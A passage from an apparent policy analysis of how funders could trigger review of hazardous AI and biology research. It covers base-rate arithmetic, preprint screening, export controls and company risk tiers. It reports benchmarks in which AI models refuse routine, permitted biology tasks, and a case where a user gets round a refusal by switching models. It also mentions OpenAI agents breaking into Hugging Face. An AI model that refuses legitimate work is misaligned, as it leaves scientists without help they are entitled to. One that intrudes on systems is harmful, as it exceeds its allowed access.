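If the method works, somebody will almost certainly apply it to a model that can hack. That exceeds the "non-trivial likelihood" in the 2024 policy, so a reviewer who read the policy literally would send the paper to a committee. A colleague would object that the policy covers what the research itself results in, and that this outcome depends on decisions by many other people. The colleague's reading is more practical, because the literal one would also cover faster chips and better programming tools. But under the colleague's reading, a trigger based on named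 capabilities misses some of the research with the widest effects. The category of automated AI research hardly helps, because the company thresholds describe something close to a whole research workforce, and no single method amounts to that.

#### An interpretability paper that uses a biology model

Interpretability research studies what the numbers inside a model represent. A team proposes to look inside a published DNA model for patterns that become active on particular kinds of gene. It chose a DNA model because biologists already know what many genes do, so the findings are easy to check.

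The team would call this study computer science, and a clerk who saw the word "genome" would probably call it biology. Under the narrower definition, the study creates no capability of concern, since the model can do the same things before and after it. But suppose one pattern corresponds to genes that make bacteria more virulent, and strengthening that pattern makes the model write more of those genes. The paper would then give readers a way to control an ability that had been hard to use.

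The reviewers may or may not expect this, depending partly on how they read the plan. One believes the team will only observe the patterns, as it says. The other knows that adjusting a pattern takes little more code than observing it, and that researchers often make such adjustments to confirm what a pattern means. They may also weigh the benefits differently, because the same discovery could help a developer remove the dangerous ability. Neither can settle these questions from the proposal, since nobody yet knows which patterns the team will find. A duty to stop and report an unexpected result, like the one in the July 2026 policy, would suit this project better than a decision made before it starts.

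## How many harmless papers a broad category would catch

Careful reviewers would agree that most papers in biology and computer security are harmless, though they may disagree about a protein-structure predictor or a benchmark of software flaws. A trigger that names only a broad category sends the harmless papers to review too. The share of flagged papers that deserve review depends largely on how rare hazardous papers are.

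### The arithmetic of rare hazards

Suppose that 10,000 papers reach a funder or a conference in a year and that 10 of them are of real concern. A trigger catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,990. It therefore flags

(0.9 × 10) + (0.05 × 9,990) ≈ 509 papers.

Only 9 of these are hazardous, so the trigger's precision is about 1.8%. In general,

precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)),

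where s is the trigger's sensitivity, p the share of all papers that are hazardous, and f the share of harmless papers that it wrongly flags.

A 5% error rate produces many false flags here because it applies to a group 999 times as large as the hazardous one. Better sensitivity would barely help, because even if the trigger caught all ten hazardous papers, they would make up less than 2% of the papers it flagged. For half of the flagged papers to be hazardous, the trigger could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of the harmless ones.

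The result also depends on the assumption that 10 in 10,000 papers are hazardous. If 100 were, the same trigger would have a precision of about 15%. Nobody seems to have measured the true share for machine learning research.

### Screening two years of biology preprints

The closest thing to a real trial comes from biology. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for dual-use content in 52,713 English-language papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server where biologists share papers before peer review.

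In the first stage, software searched titles and abstracts for agent names, laboratory protocols and policy terms. These search terms came from the 2024 US policy and the control list of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. This filter kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%.

In the second stage, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the 1,000 most recent of those preprints on 17 criteria, from 0 for no evidence to 5 for explicit evidence. Nine criteria covered DURC, three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five, which the team devised, covered practical details such as production methods. The model scored each preprint three times, with the categories in a different order each time, and the team flagged a preprint if it averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

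This flagged 232 of the 1,000. The pandemic criteria accounted for 142 and the DURC criteria for 114, with some overlap, and 13 preprints reached the cutoff in all three groups. If the other 1,361 preprints that passed the filter were flagged at the same rate, the two stages together would flag about 548, or 1% of everything on the server.

One flagged paper investigated how a bat virus related to SARS-CoV-2 infects bat and human cells, which Sharma and colleagues call a legitimate public health goal. They do not claim that any flagged preprint is dangerous, so nobody can calculate the method's precision from their results. If one preprint in a thousand were hazardous, as in the invented example, the server would hold about 53 hazardous ones. Even if the method found all of them, its precision would be just under 10%.

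The team also scored 500 random preprints that the keyword filter had rejected. These averaged 0.02, compared with 1.16 for preprints that had passed, so the filter probably discards little that the model would have flagged. But a few rejected preprints could still have scored high despite the low average, and a single missed paper among the 500 would represent about 100 across the server.

The study has several other weaknesses:

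- The model saw only titles and abstracts, while the details that matter most for misuse are usually in the methods, supplements and code.
- The team did no large-scale check against human judgement.
- A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same 1,000 preprints an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. The number of flags may therefore depend heavily on which model does the reading.
- GPT-4.1 did not always agree with itself. The team measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The values ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, and only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. For the second model, the paper reports that ten criteria reached this level, but its own figures show only five.
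- The labels of the criteria are inconsistent. The sixth is "tissue tropism" in the chart of scores and "immune evasion" in the table of agreement, so a reader cannot tell which of these the model scored consistently.

The method would also need different keywords for machine learning. The keywords printed in the paper's appendix are all names of pathogens, toxins and chemical agents. A paper on designing bacteriophage genomes with a DNA model could easily mention none of them.

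### Reviewing all of "AI for biology"

A much simpler trigger would flag every paper that applies AI to biology. It would catch all the hazardous papers in the field, and its precision would equal the share of the field's papers that are hazardous.

Epoch AI's database lists 1,196 biological AI models, which is a minimum for the size of this category, though it counts models rather than papers. The earlier study that RAND mentions rated 13 of 57 leading biological tools as high concern. If those 13 were the only hazardous models in the database, about 1% of the models flagged by this category would be hazardous. If the 57 tools were typical of the database, the share would be 23%. The true figure is probably between the two, because leading tools are likely to be more capable than the rest.

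Papers that only use such a model are presumably much more common and less often hazardous. If one bioRxiv preprint in ten used machine learning, which is a guess, reviewers would have to read about 5,300 of the 52,713 preprints under this category. That is nearly ten times as many as the keyword filter and language model would flag together.

The label "dual use" is broader still. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of machine learning that deals with human language. The survey defined dual use as any task that someone could intentionally use for a harmful secondary purpose. Of the 48 people who completed it, 56% agreed with the definition, but most found it too vague and wanted words such as "task" and "harmful" explained.

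The respondents also rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among research areas with at least three answers, the averages ranged from 2.7 for searching and mining text to 4.3 for applications. The sample is small and the survey predates ChatGPT, but the results suggest that researchers in nearly every part of the field would answer at least "possibly" if asked on a form whether someone could misuse their work. Kaffee and colleagues cite an earlier warning that defining dual use too broadly can make the risks unmanageable.

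### How an export control reached ordinary security research

Governments have already written a broad category into computer security rules and then had to amend it. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes how the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, to add "intrusion software" to its list. Companies can still export listed products, but they need a government licence.

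The definition of intrusion software covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections that also either extracted data or changed a program's normal course to make it follow outside instructions. The countries controlled the tools for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Officials involved in the drafting indicated that they had never meant to catch legitimate research tools, according to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*.

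But people who defend computers use many of the same techniques as attackers. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed a rule to apply the controls in the United States. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, sent the agency a comment listing ordinary work that the wording would cover.

One example was the malware sandbox, a sealed environment in which antivirus companies run captured malware to see what it does. A sandbox is built to communicate with intrusion software, so it met the description. Training courses and competitions did too, because students practise by breaking into deliberately weak programs. So did tools that automatically produce attacks on a company's own software to show which flaws most need fixing. Even the standard demonstration of a flaw, which makes a vulnerable program open the Windows calculator,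 counted as intrusion software, so tools for producing such demonstrations were controlled.

The Bureau had already said in an FAQ that the rule would not control attack code itself or anything already published. Bratus objected that researchers need to exchange explanations of how an attack works as well as samples of it, often under confidentiality agreements before publication. Sharing controlled information with a foreign citizen inside the United States could also count as an export, and many graduate students in the field are foreign. A legal analysis in Just Security warned that countries would struggle to write rules that covered commercial spyware but not vulnerability information or programs that update other software.

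The wording also left out some dangerous work. The Bureau said it would not control technology for developing malware that only damaged or destroyed systems, because the definition covered taking data and redirecting programs.

The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal after receiving many critical comments. US negotiators failed to get the other members to narrow the text in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The new version covered software for "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of the broader category of software designed to operate or communicate with it. It also exempted software updates authorised by a system's owner and the sharing of technology for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to attacks. Hinck noted that the broad definition of intrusion software might still cover legitimate security tools used for other purposes.

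The critics had an interest in looser rules, and they were predicting the effects of a US proposal that never took effect. But the 2017 amendment addressed several of their specific complaints, which suggests the complaints had some substance. The amendment came four years after the original wording, though.

### Biology safeguards that block scientists

AI companies already apply something like a category trigger to the questions people ask their models. A filter checks each request, and the model may also refuse to answer. Several research groups tested these safeguards on biology in 2026.

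*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. In one routine task, a user wants small proteins that bind to cobra toxin, as in work on antivenom. In one hazardous task, a user asks for help producing a protein described only in an attached file, which turns out to contain a toxin.

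Across 16 combinations of models and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The filters seemed to react mainly to words such as "pathogen", which the routine tasks contained and the hazardous ones avoided. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks before GPT-5.5 processed them, and the model itself refused another 4%.

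The team deliberately used alarming vocabulary in the routine tasks, and says that these are not "perfectly safe" tasks that a model should never refuse. The 74% is therefore not an error rate for everyday biology. The authors also work for companies in this field, which would probably benefit from looser filters.

*BioTIER* (2026), another benchmark, has one set of prompts that a model should refuse and another that it should answer. The most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 96.4% on the first set but answered only 76.3% of the permitted prompts. At these rates, if 10 of 10,000 requests were hazardous, it would refuse about 2,380 requests, and only 0.4% of those refusals would be correct. It should make fewer mistakes on real requests, because most of the wrong refusals in the test were of prompts near the boundary between permitted and hazardous. Most of the other highly cautious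 models answered more than 85% of the permitted prompts.

A model can refuse more requests without getting better at telling harmless ones from hazardous ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models sets of three prompts that described the same protein-design task but changed the target: an ordinary human protein, a target from a fairly dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a target from a select agent or similarly dangerous organism. xAI's Grok 4.20 distinguished best between the human targets and the most dangerous ones, although six models refused more prompts overall. Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished between them much less well than earlier versions did and was no better at catching the dangerous targets, which suggests that its additional refusals were mainly of harmless work.

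Individual scientists report similar problems. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models about a method for removing human DNA from patient samples, which makes it easier to identify an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor and four leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, all answered. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. This was only one question, but it shows how easily a user can get around a refusal by switching models. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers' work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

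OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now have trusted-access programmes, which vet users before giving them advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Vetting helps with the base-rate problem because, if known scientists skip the strictest filter, most of their harmless requests no longer trigger it, and hazardous requests make up a larger share of those that still do.

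*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that AI companies should rely on the judgement of universities and other institutions instead of guessing a user's intentions from a conversation. Most biological designs need laboratory work before they have any effect, which usually requires an institution. A research funder could rely on institutions more easily than an AI company could, because it already knows where its applicants work.

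An institution's name is not always reassuring, though. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes a user affiliated with a military research institute who wanted help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic said that intent is hard to judge in such cases because vaccine research often uses the same methods. According to Leong, its newest models reject all dual-use biology questions. This avoids the need to judge intent, but it also turns away vaccine researchers.

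### When over-flagging is tolerable

Unlike a refusal, which ends a task, a trigger for research review only starts an assessment. A first screen can therefore flag many harmless papers without doing much damage, as long as someone can clear them quickly.

There seem to be no good data on how long such reviews take, so the table uses assumptions. One trained person spends ten minutes on each flagged paper and passes a tenth of the papers to a committee. The committee has five members, the minimum under the 2014 policy, and every member spends three hours on each paper. The bioRxiv rows cover two years of preprints.

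| Trigger | Papers flagged | Hours if the committee reviews all of them | Hours with a ten-minute look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example with 10,000 papers | 509 | 7,600 | 850 |
| bioRxiv, keywords and language model | 548 | 8,200 | 910 |
| bioRxiv, keywords alone | 2,361 | 35,400 | 3,900 |
| bioRxiv, all machine learning, if that is a tenth of preprints | 5,271 | 79,100 | 8,800 |

With a quick first look, reviewing the papers that the invented trigger catches takes about half of one person's working year. The committee sees 51 papers, and nine of them are hazardous if the first reader has missed nothing. That is a reasonable use of a committee's time, even though 98% of the papers the trigger catches are harmless. Reviewing every machine learning preprint on bioRxiv without the first look would take about 22 full-time reviewers.

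Ten minutes is probably enough to clear a paper on crop yields, but not an interpretability study of a DNA model. If the first look took two hours on average, the total for the invented trigger would roughly double, to 1,800 hours. The first reader may also make mistakes, especially if they are used to finding that 98 of every 100 flagged papers are harmless. A reader who wrongly cleared three in ten hazardous papers would reduce the sensitivity of the whole process from 90% to 63%.

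Over-flagging also does more harm if a flag has consequences beyond the review itself. If each flagged project had to stop for two weeks while waiting for its ten-minute look, the 500 harmless projects would lose about 19 years in total. The proposed US export rule would have caused similar delays by requiring some researchers to get a licence before sharing their work.

The main problem with the defence is that it assumes a broad trigger catches most of the hazardous papers. Tests of AI safeguards show that this need not be true. Suppose a filter that reacts to alarming words flags 40% of harmless papers but only 20% of hazardous ones. It would flag about 4,000 of the 10,000 papers, including only two of the ten hazardous ones. Reviewers would find more hazardous papers, on average, by picking the same number at random. A faster second look would not help, because the other eight would never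 reach it.

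## Risk tiers for models as triggers for reviewing research

A model's risk tier depends on what the model could do when its developer tested it, so careful wording in a proposal doesn't change the tier, though it could change the result of a word filter. A funder could look up the tier of each model mentioned in a proposal and send the project to reviewers if any tier was high enough. This works only if someone has assigned the tiers before the project starts and the funder has some reason to trust them.

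### How a developer assigns a tier

OpenAI sets out its procedure in the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The main steps are these:

1. The company writes a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
2. It turns the threat model into thresholds. A High model significantly increases an existing risk, while a Critical one creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.
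3. It decides which models to test. These include every frontier model that it plans to release. An existing model may need new tests if OpenAI lets users fine-tune it or publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model.
4. It runs automated tests with warning scores chosen beforehand. The tested version almost never refuses a request and runs with the best available software, because a determined attacker would try to arrange the same.
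5. If the results are unclear, it can commission slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model.
6. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, weighs the evidence and recommends a decision. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

The panel considers the quality of the tests as well as the scores when it makes its decision. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, because better software may bring out more. Singer and colleagues, for example, added a software layer that enabled models that had been failing at network attacks to carry them out fairly successfully.

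Google DeepMind's procedure is similar. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests and then a broader assessment, which ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, presumably to follow abilities below a critical level.

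Anthropic also sets thresholds, but no longer specifies in advance which tests it will use to decide whether a model has reached one. It says AI is developing too quickly for that much detail.

Testing often fails to produce a clear answer, and companies then have to choose between risking too much protection and risking too little. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons-related misuse because it could no longer rule out the danger, as it had for earlier models, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Two months later OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

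A high tier may therefore mean that a model has a dangerous ability, or only that its developer couldn't show that it lacks one. Either is a reasonable basis for starting a review. But precautionary tiers will become more common as models improve and the tests get too easy for them. With each model, Anthropic found it harder to rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It stopped relying on that judgement alone and promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Unlike a tier, this trigger compares a new model with a named older one.

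### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Until February 2026, passing a threshold in Anthropic's policy triggered a fixed set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold once the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete. If it couldn't put the safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

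Version 3.0 kept thresholds but loosened the link between them and the safeguards. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures unilaterally. The old policy had promised to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic says it made the change because, if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

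The rewrite also replaced most of the fixed safety levels with a call for developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. The company also added public Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals that it grades itself on, and public Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models and the safeguards together. GovAI notes that some firm commitments remain, including at least ASL-3 protections at both chemical and biological thresholds.

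The thresholds matter more to a funder than the safeguards do, and the thresholds stayed in place. But a funder whose rules used the phrase "any ASL-3 model" would have had to rewrite them.

### What a tier requires of the developer

The table covers the tiers that matter most for the cases below. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons.

| Tier | Main duties or plans |
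|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Protect the model against theft during development; have safeguards against misuse in biology and cyber before release; in cyber, also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | Have safeguards during development, even if no release is planned; halt development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
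| Anthropic, CB-1 | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including filters, vetted access, rewards for people who find ways round the safeguards, and security controls |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Extend those protections to more uses; identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on them |
| Anthropic, automated research | Log and analyse all critical AI development work; pursue ambitious security research; test the model's behaviour; publish Risk Reports with outside review |
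| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Review the case for the model's safety before release; for AI research abilities, also before large-scale internal use |

None of these tiers appears to require any of the three companies to review research papers. The duties they impose concern the model itself, who can use it and how well the company protects it.

Some of these checks come close to research oversight. Anthropic's plan to log its development work includes using AI to look for training processes or data that conflict with its published principles for Claude. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on reviewing models before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and says a model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. An employee who wrote a paper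 about a dangerous training method could presumably pass all of these checks, because they assess whether a model is safe to run, not whether a method is safe to describe.

### When each tier became known

A trigger for research review has to work early, so the date of a designation matters as much as the level.

| Model | Tier | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | At launch, July 2025 |
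| GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber, as a precaution | At launch, February 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | During development: possible on 7 August 2026, confirmed on 1 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | At launch, September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in cyber | At launch, November 2026 |

Developers usually know more, and earlier, than these dates suggest, because they test models before launching them. Astra is the best-documented case. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the tier two weeks after that. OpenAI explained that,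 with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI therefore knew the tier before release, but only once it had a model to test. A reviewer who had to approve the project before training would have had no tier to look up.

GPT-6 Cyber's tier was easier to predict. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI built the model to find and exploit security flaws, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, already had a High rating. OpenAI reported that the new model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Anyone reading a proposal for such a model could have guessed a rating of at least High, though the guess would have been based on the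 model's purpose and its predecessor's tier.

Anthropic recently announced that it had reached a threshold before it had a model that clearly met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document that accompanies the model), dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

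The two statements are compatible because Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes *or expects* the required doubling in the rate of progress, which means two years of progress in one. If better hardware and methods together normally multiply effective compute by 9 each year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81. But the threshold describes a company's pace, so a funder could not attach the result to any particular model. A list of models would show Mythos 5.2 below the threshold, although its developer had announced that the threshold was met.

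### How AI companies review their own papers

The companies do review research before publication, but apparently under separate rules that have little to do with tiers.

The Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" faced a six-month embargo, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher said that the company had stopped work that made its Gemini model look bad compared with rivals. The newspaper described the motive as mainly competitive. A review like this may well delay a hazardous paper, but only if the paper is also useful to a competitor.

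Google had tried a trigger based on subject matter some years before. In December 2020, Reuters reported that the company had introduced a "sensitive topics" review, under which researchers consulted its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing topics such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Reuters also reported that Google asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. This is the closest known example of a company using a list of topics to select papers for review, and it shows that such a list can easily end up protecting the company's reputation.

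OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, training compute and methods, citing both competition and safety. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish research aimed at making AI systems more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Because this rule depends on the purpose of the work, it would cover a method like the one in *DeepSeekMath* even if the experiment used only a small model.

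Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now also assesses significant algorithmic advances before including them in training, both for safety and for how easily people could still monitor the resulting models. Of all these practices, this is the closest to what a research committee would do, because it reviews a method at an early stage. However, the review only determines whether Anthropic may use the method, not whether anyone may publish it.

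Outsiders know little about how often these reviews stop a paper, or why. A funder couldn't rely on them even for research inside the companies, let alone at universities.

### The model a project makes and the model it uses

A rule that refers to "projects involving a high-tier model" could mean projects that produce such a model or projects that use one, which are very different triggers for review.

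At the proposal stage, the tier of the model a project will *produce* can only be forecast, much as the plant pathologist could only guess whether her bacterium would become more virulent. Assigning the tier also requires someone to test the model. OpenAI has a standing panel and specialists for this, but a university group that trains a model for a paper has neither. Even proper tests would often give a low tier to a small model trained with a risky method. For example, a new way to teach hacking, tried on a 7-billion-parameter model, might produce a model that hacks poorly, but the paper could still influence how others train more capable ones.

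This trigger could still be useful as a second checkpoint. If a finished model turned out to be more dangerous than expected, the team would have to stop and report it before publishing, as biologists must under the July 2026 policy.

The tier of the model a project *uses* is usually known at the start, provided the developer has published one. A clerk can look up the model by name, so this is the use of tiers that most resembles the pathogen list.

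The two studies of network-attack agents both appeared in 2025, but OpenAI did not treat any model as High in cyber until GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. If the teams used OpenAI's models, a trigger set at that level would have missed both studies. A rule that counted a High rating in any area might have caught the later one, because OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High in biology since August 2025. But that would have been a coincidence, since a biology rating is unrelated to an attack on a university network.

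By late 2026, a review trigger based on model risk tiers is more likely to cover too much research than too little. As leading models reach the high tiers, a growing share of ordinary research uses one. A historian who transcribes letters with the best available model would need a review, and so would thousands of others. A pathogen list avoids this problem because few researchers in unrelated fields have any reason to keep a listed pathogen such as anthrax.

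One way to narrow the trigger is to ask whether a project needs a restricted version of a model. CNA reports that GPT-6 Cyber is open only to selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for authorised security work. Anthropic likewise exempts some trusted users from its filters. Researchers have to apply for such access, so they can answer yes or no at the start of a project, and the company can confirm the answer. The historian would answer no, while a team building attack agents would probably answer yes unless it used an openly available model, which requires no permission.

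A tier describes the model as its developer tested it, so it can also become outdated if the project changes the model, even through a few days of fine-tuning or a new software layer. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for models it fine-tunes from one below the High level, unless it has reason to think their abilities have grown significantly. That is sensible for routine updates, but a funder should not make the same assumption when reviewing a project whose aim is to increase a model's hacking ability.

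### The EU's list of models with systemic risk

The risk tiers companies assign to their models are scattered across system cards and blog posts. Article 52(6) of the EU's AI Act requires something closer to the US government's pathogen list. The European Commission must publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information.

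The Commission does not appear to have published the list yet, and the article sets no deadline for doing so. Developers have had to notify the Commission of qualifying models since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then, so a list published now could be incomplete.

The list would probably be short enough to use. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models worldwide above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, though not all of them would be on the EU market and the count is certainly higher by now. A public authority would maintain the list under one definition for all developers, which is a clear advantage over company tiers. A graduate student who cannot find out how much compute went into a commercial model could check the list instead.

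But the list is mainly based on a compute threshold, so it shares most of that threshold's weaknesses as a guide to hazardous research. Being listed would show that a model is large or otherwise highly capable, but not whether it can help with a virus or a cyberattack. The criteria for designating smaller models include the number of business users, which is reasonable for a market regulator to consider but of little use to a research committee. The list would presumably omit models that only design proteins.

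A funder that used the list would also have to decide how to treat modified copies. Few fine-tuned models reach the EU's compute threshold for modifications, so a copy with its safeguards removed might never get its own entry. The funder could treat any model derived from a listed one as listed. Outsiders can often check where a model came from, because people who publish modified models usually name the original.

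### Tiers that companies set and rewrite

The most obvious objection to company tiers is that the developer assigns them, and a high tier costs the developer money and can delay its product. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new Tracked Capability Levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The same criticism applied to biologists who made the first assessment of their own projects, but their colleagues could check the name of the organism.

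The record so far is somewhat better than one would expect from this objection. OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen stronger protections when the evidence was unclear, and OpenAI announced Astra's possible Critical rating before it had confirmed it. A high rating may also help sell a security product. But the companies chose which cases to publicise, and nobody outside them can count the models that deserved a higher tier and did not get one.

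Outside checks are becoming more common. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers for Risk Reports. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reported in September that OpenAI would let outside organisations evaluate its models during training as well as after release, including their abilities in biology, chemistry, cyber and self-improvement. If such evaluators published the tier they would assign to a model, funders could compare it with the developer's own. OpenAI's principles mention responsible publication, but also the protection of confidential information.

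A more practical problem is that tiers differ between companies. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so a project that attacks networks with a Claude model has no cyber tier, while the same project with an OpenAI model has one. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025 because they played no part in its decisions, which leaves everything below High without a label. A funder would need someone with expertise to maintain a conversion table between companies.

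The definitions also change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, until May 2026 Anthropic's CB-2 threshold focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, not on replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called the change a clarification. Read literally, the new wording seems harder to meet, so the same model might be above the threshold in April and below it in June. A year earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model.

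*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before an update, and no replacement seems to have appeared since.

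Under a related clause, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. This worries critics of voluntary frameworks, but it matters less here because OpenAI's model would still be rated High, so a funder's trigger would work as before.

### Models without a tier

The largest gap is in which developers assign tiers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. They include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, but not DeepSeek, any university or any specialist developer of biological models. The companies that built ESM3 and the small model that designed toxic molecules are not listed either. The Arc Institute, which led the work on Evo 2, is also missing, although Nvidia, which helped to build the model, is listed.

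A missing risk tier is easy to misread, because the model may be harmless or nobody may have tested it. If only high tiers trigger a review, a researcher can avoid one by switching to an untested model, often unintentionally. The funder could also require review when a model has no tier, but that would include nearly every academic model.

The best evidence that outsiders can fill the gap for biology is the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in 2025. The researchers chose 57 leading tools from a pool of more than a thousand, covering several functional groups, such as protein design and the prediction of pathogen properties. They assessed how far each tool's abilities could assist misuse and how easily people could obtain it. Eight of the 13 tools in the highest group, "Red", were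 fully open, so anyone could download and modify them.

The index avoids several objections to company tiers. The people who rated the tools had not built them, they applied one method to all 57, and they included academic work. A list of 13 names would also be much easier for a clerk to use than a dozen company frameworks. Most of the Red tools are open, so no company can vet their users, and a funder's review is one of the few remaining chances to ask what a project is for.

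Its main weakness is coverage. The 57 tools equal about 5% of the 1,196 biological models in Epoch AI's database, and new ones appear constantly. The ratings are expert judgements about potential misuse, and as with designed viruses, nobody can fully test them without doing something dangerous. Publishing the names of the riskiest tools may also help someone looking for one.

An index like this can only rate tools that already exist, so it would not have stopped the creators of the 13 Red tools from training and releasing them. It could, however, flag later projects that propose to build on them.

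## Datasets of concern as a listed input

A list of datasets could trigger a review earlier than an index of finished tools, such as RAND's, because a team has to obtain its data before it can train a model.

A dataset also resembles a pathogen more closely than a compute total, a capability or a risk tier does. It has a name and, in a public archive, usually an accession number that identifies the record. It has a holder, such as the archive or the laboratory that made the measurements. A researcher acquires it at a particular moment, by downloading the files or signing an agreement. A clerk can ask about the name, the holder and the acquisition before a project starts.

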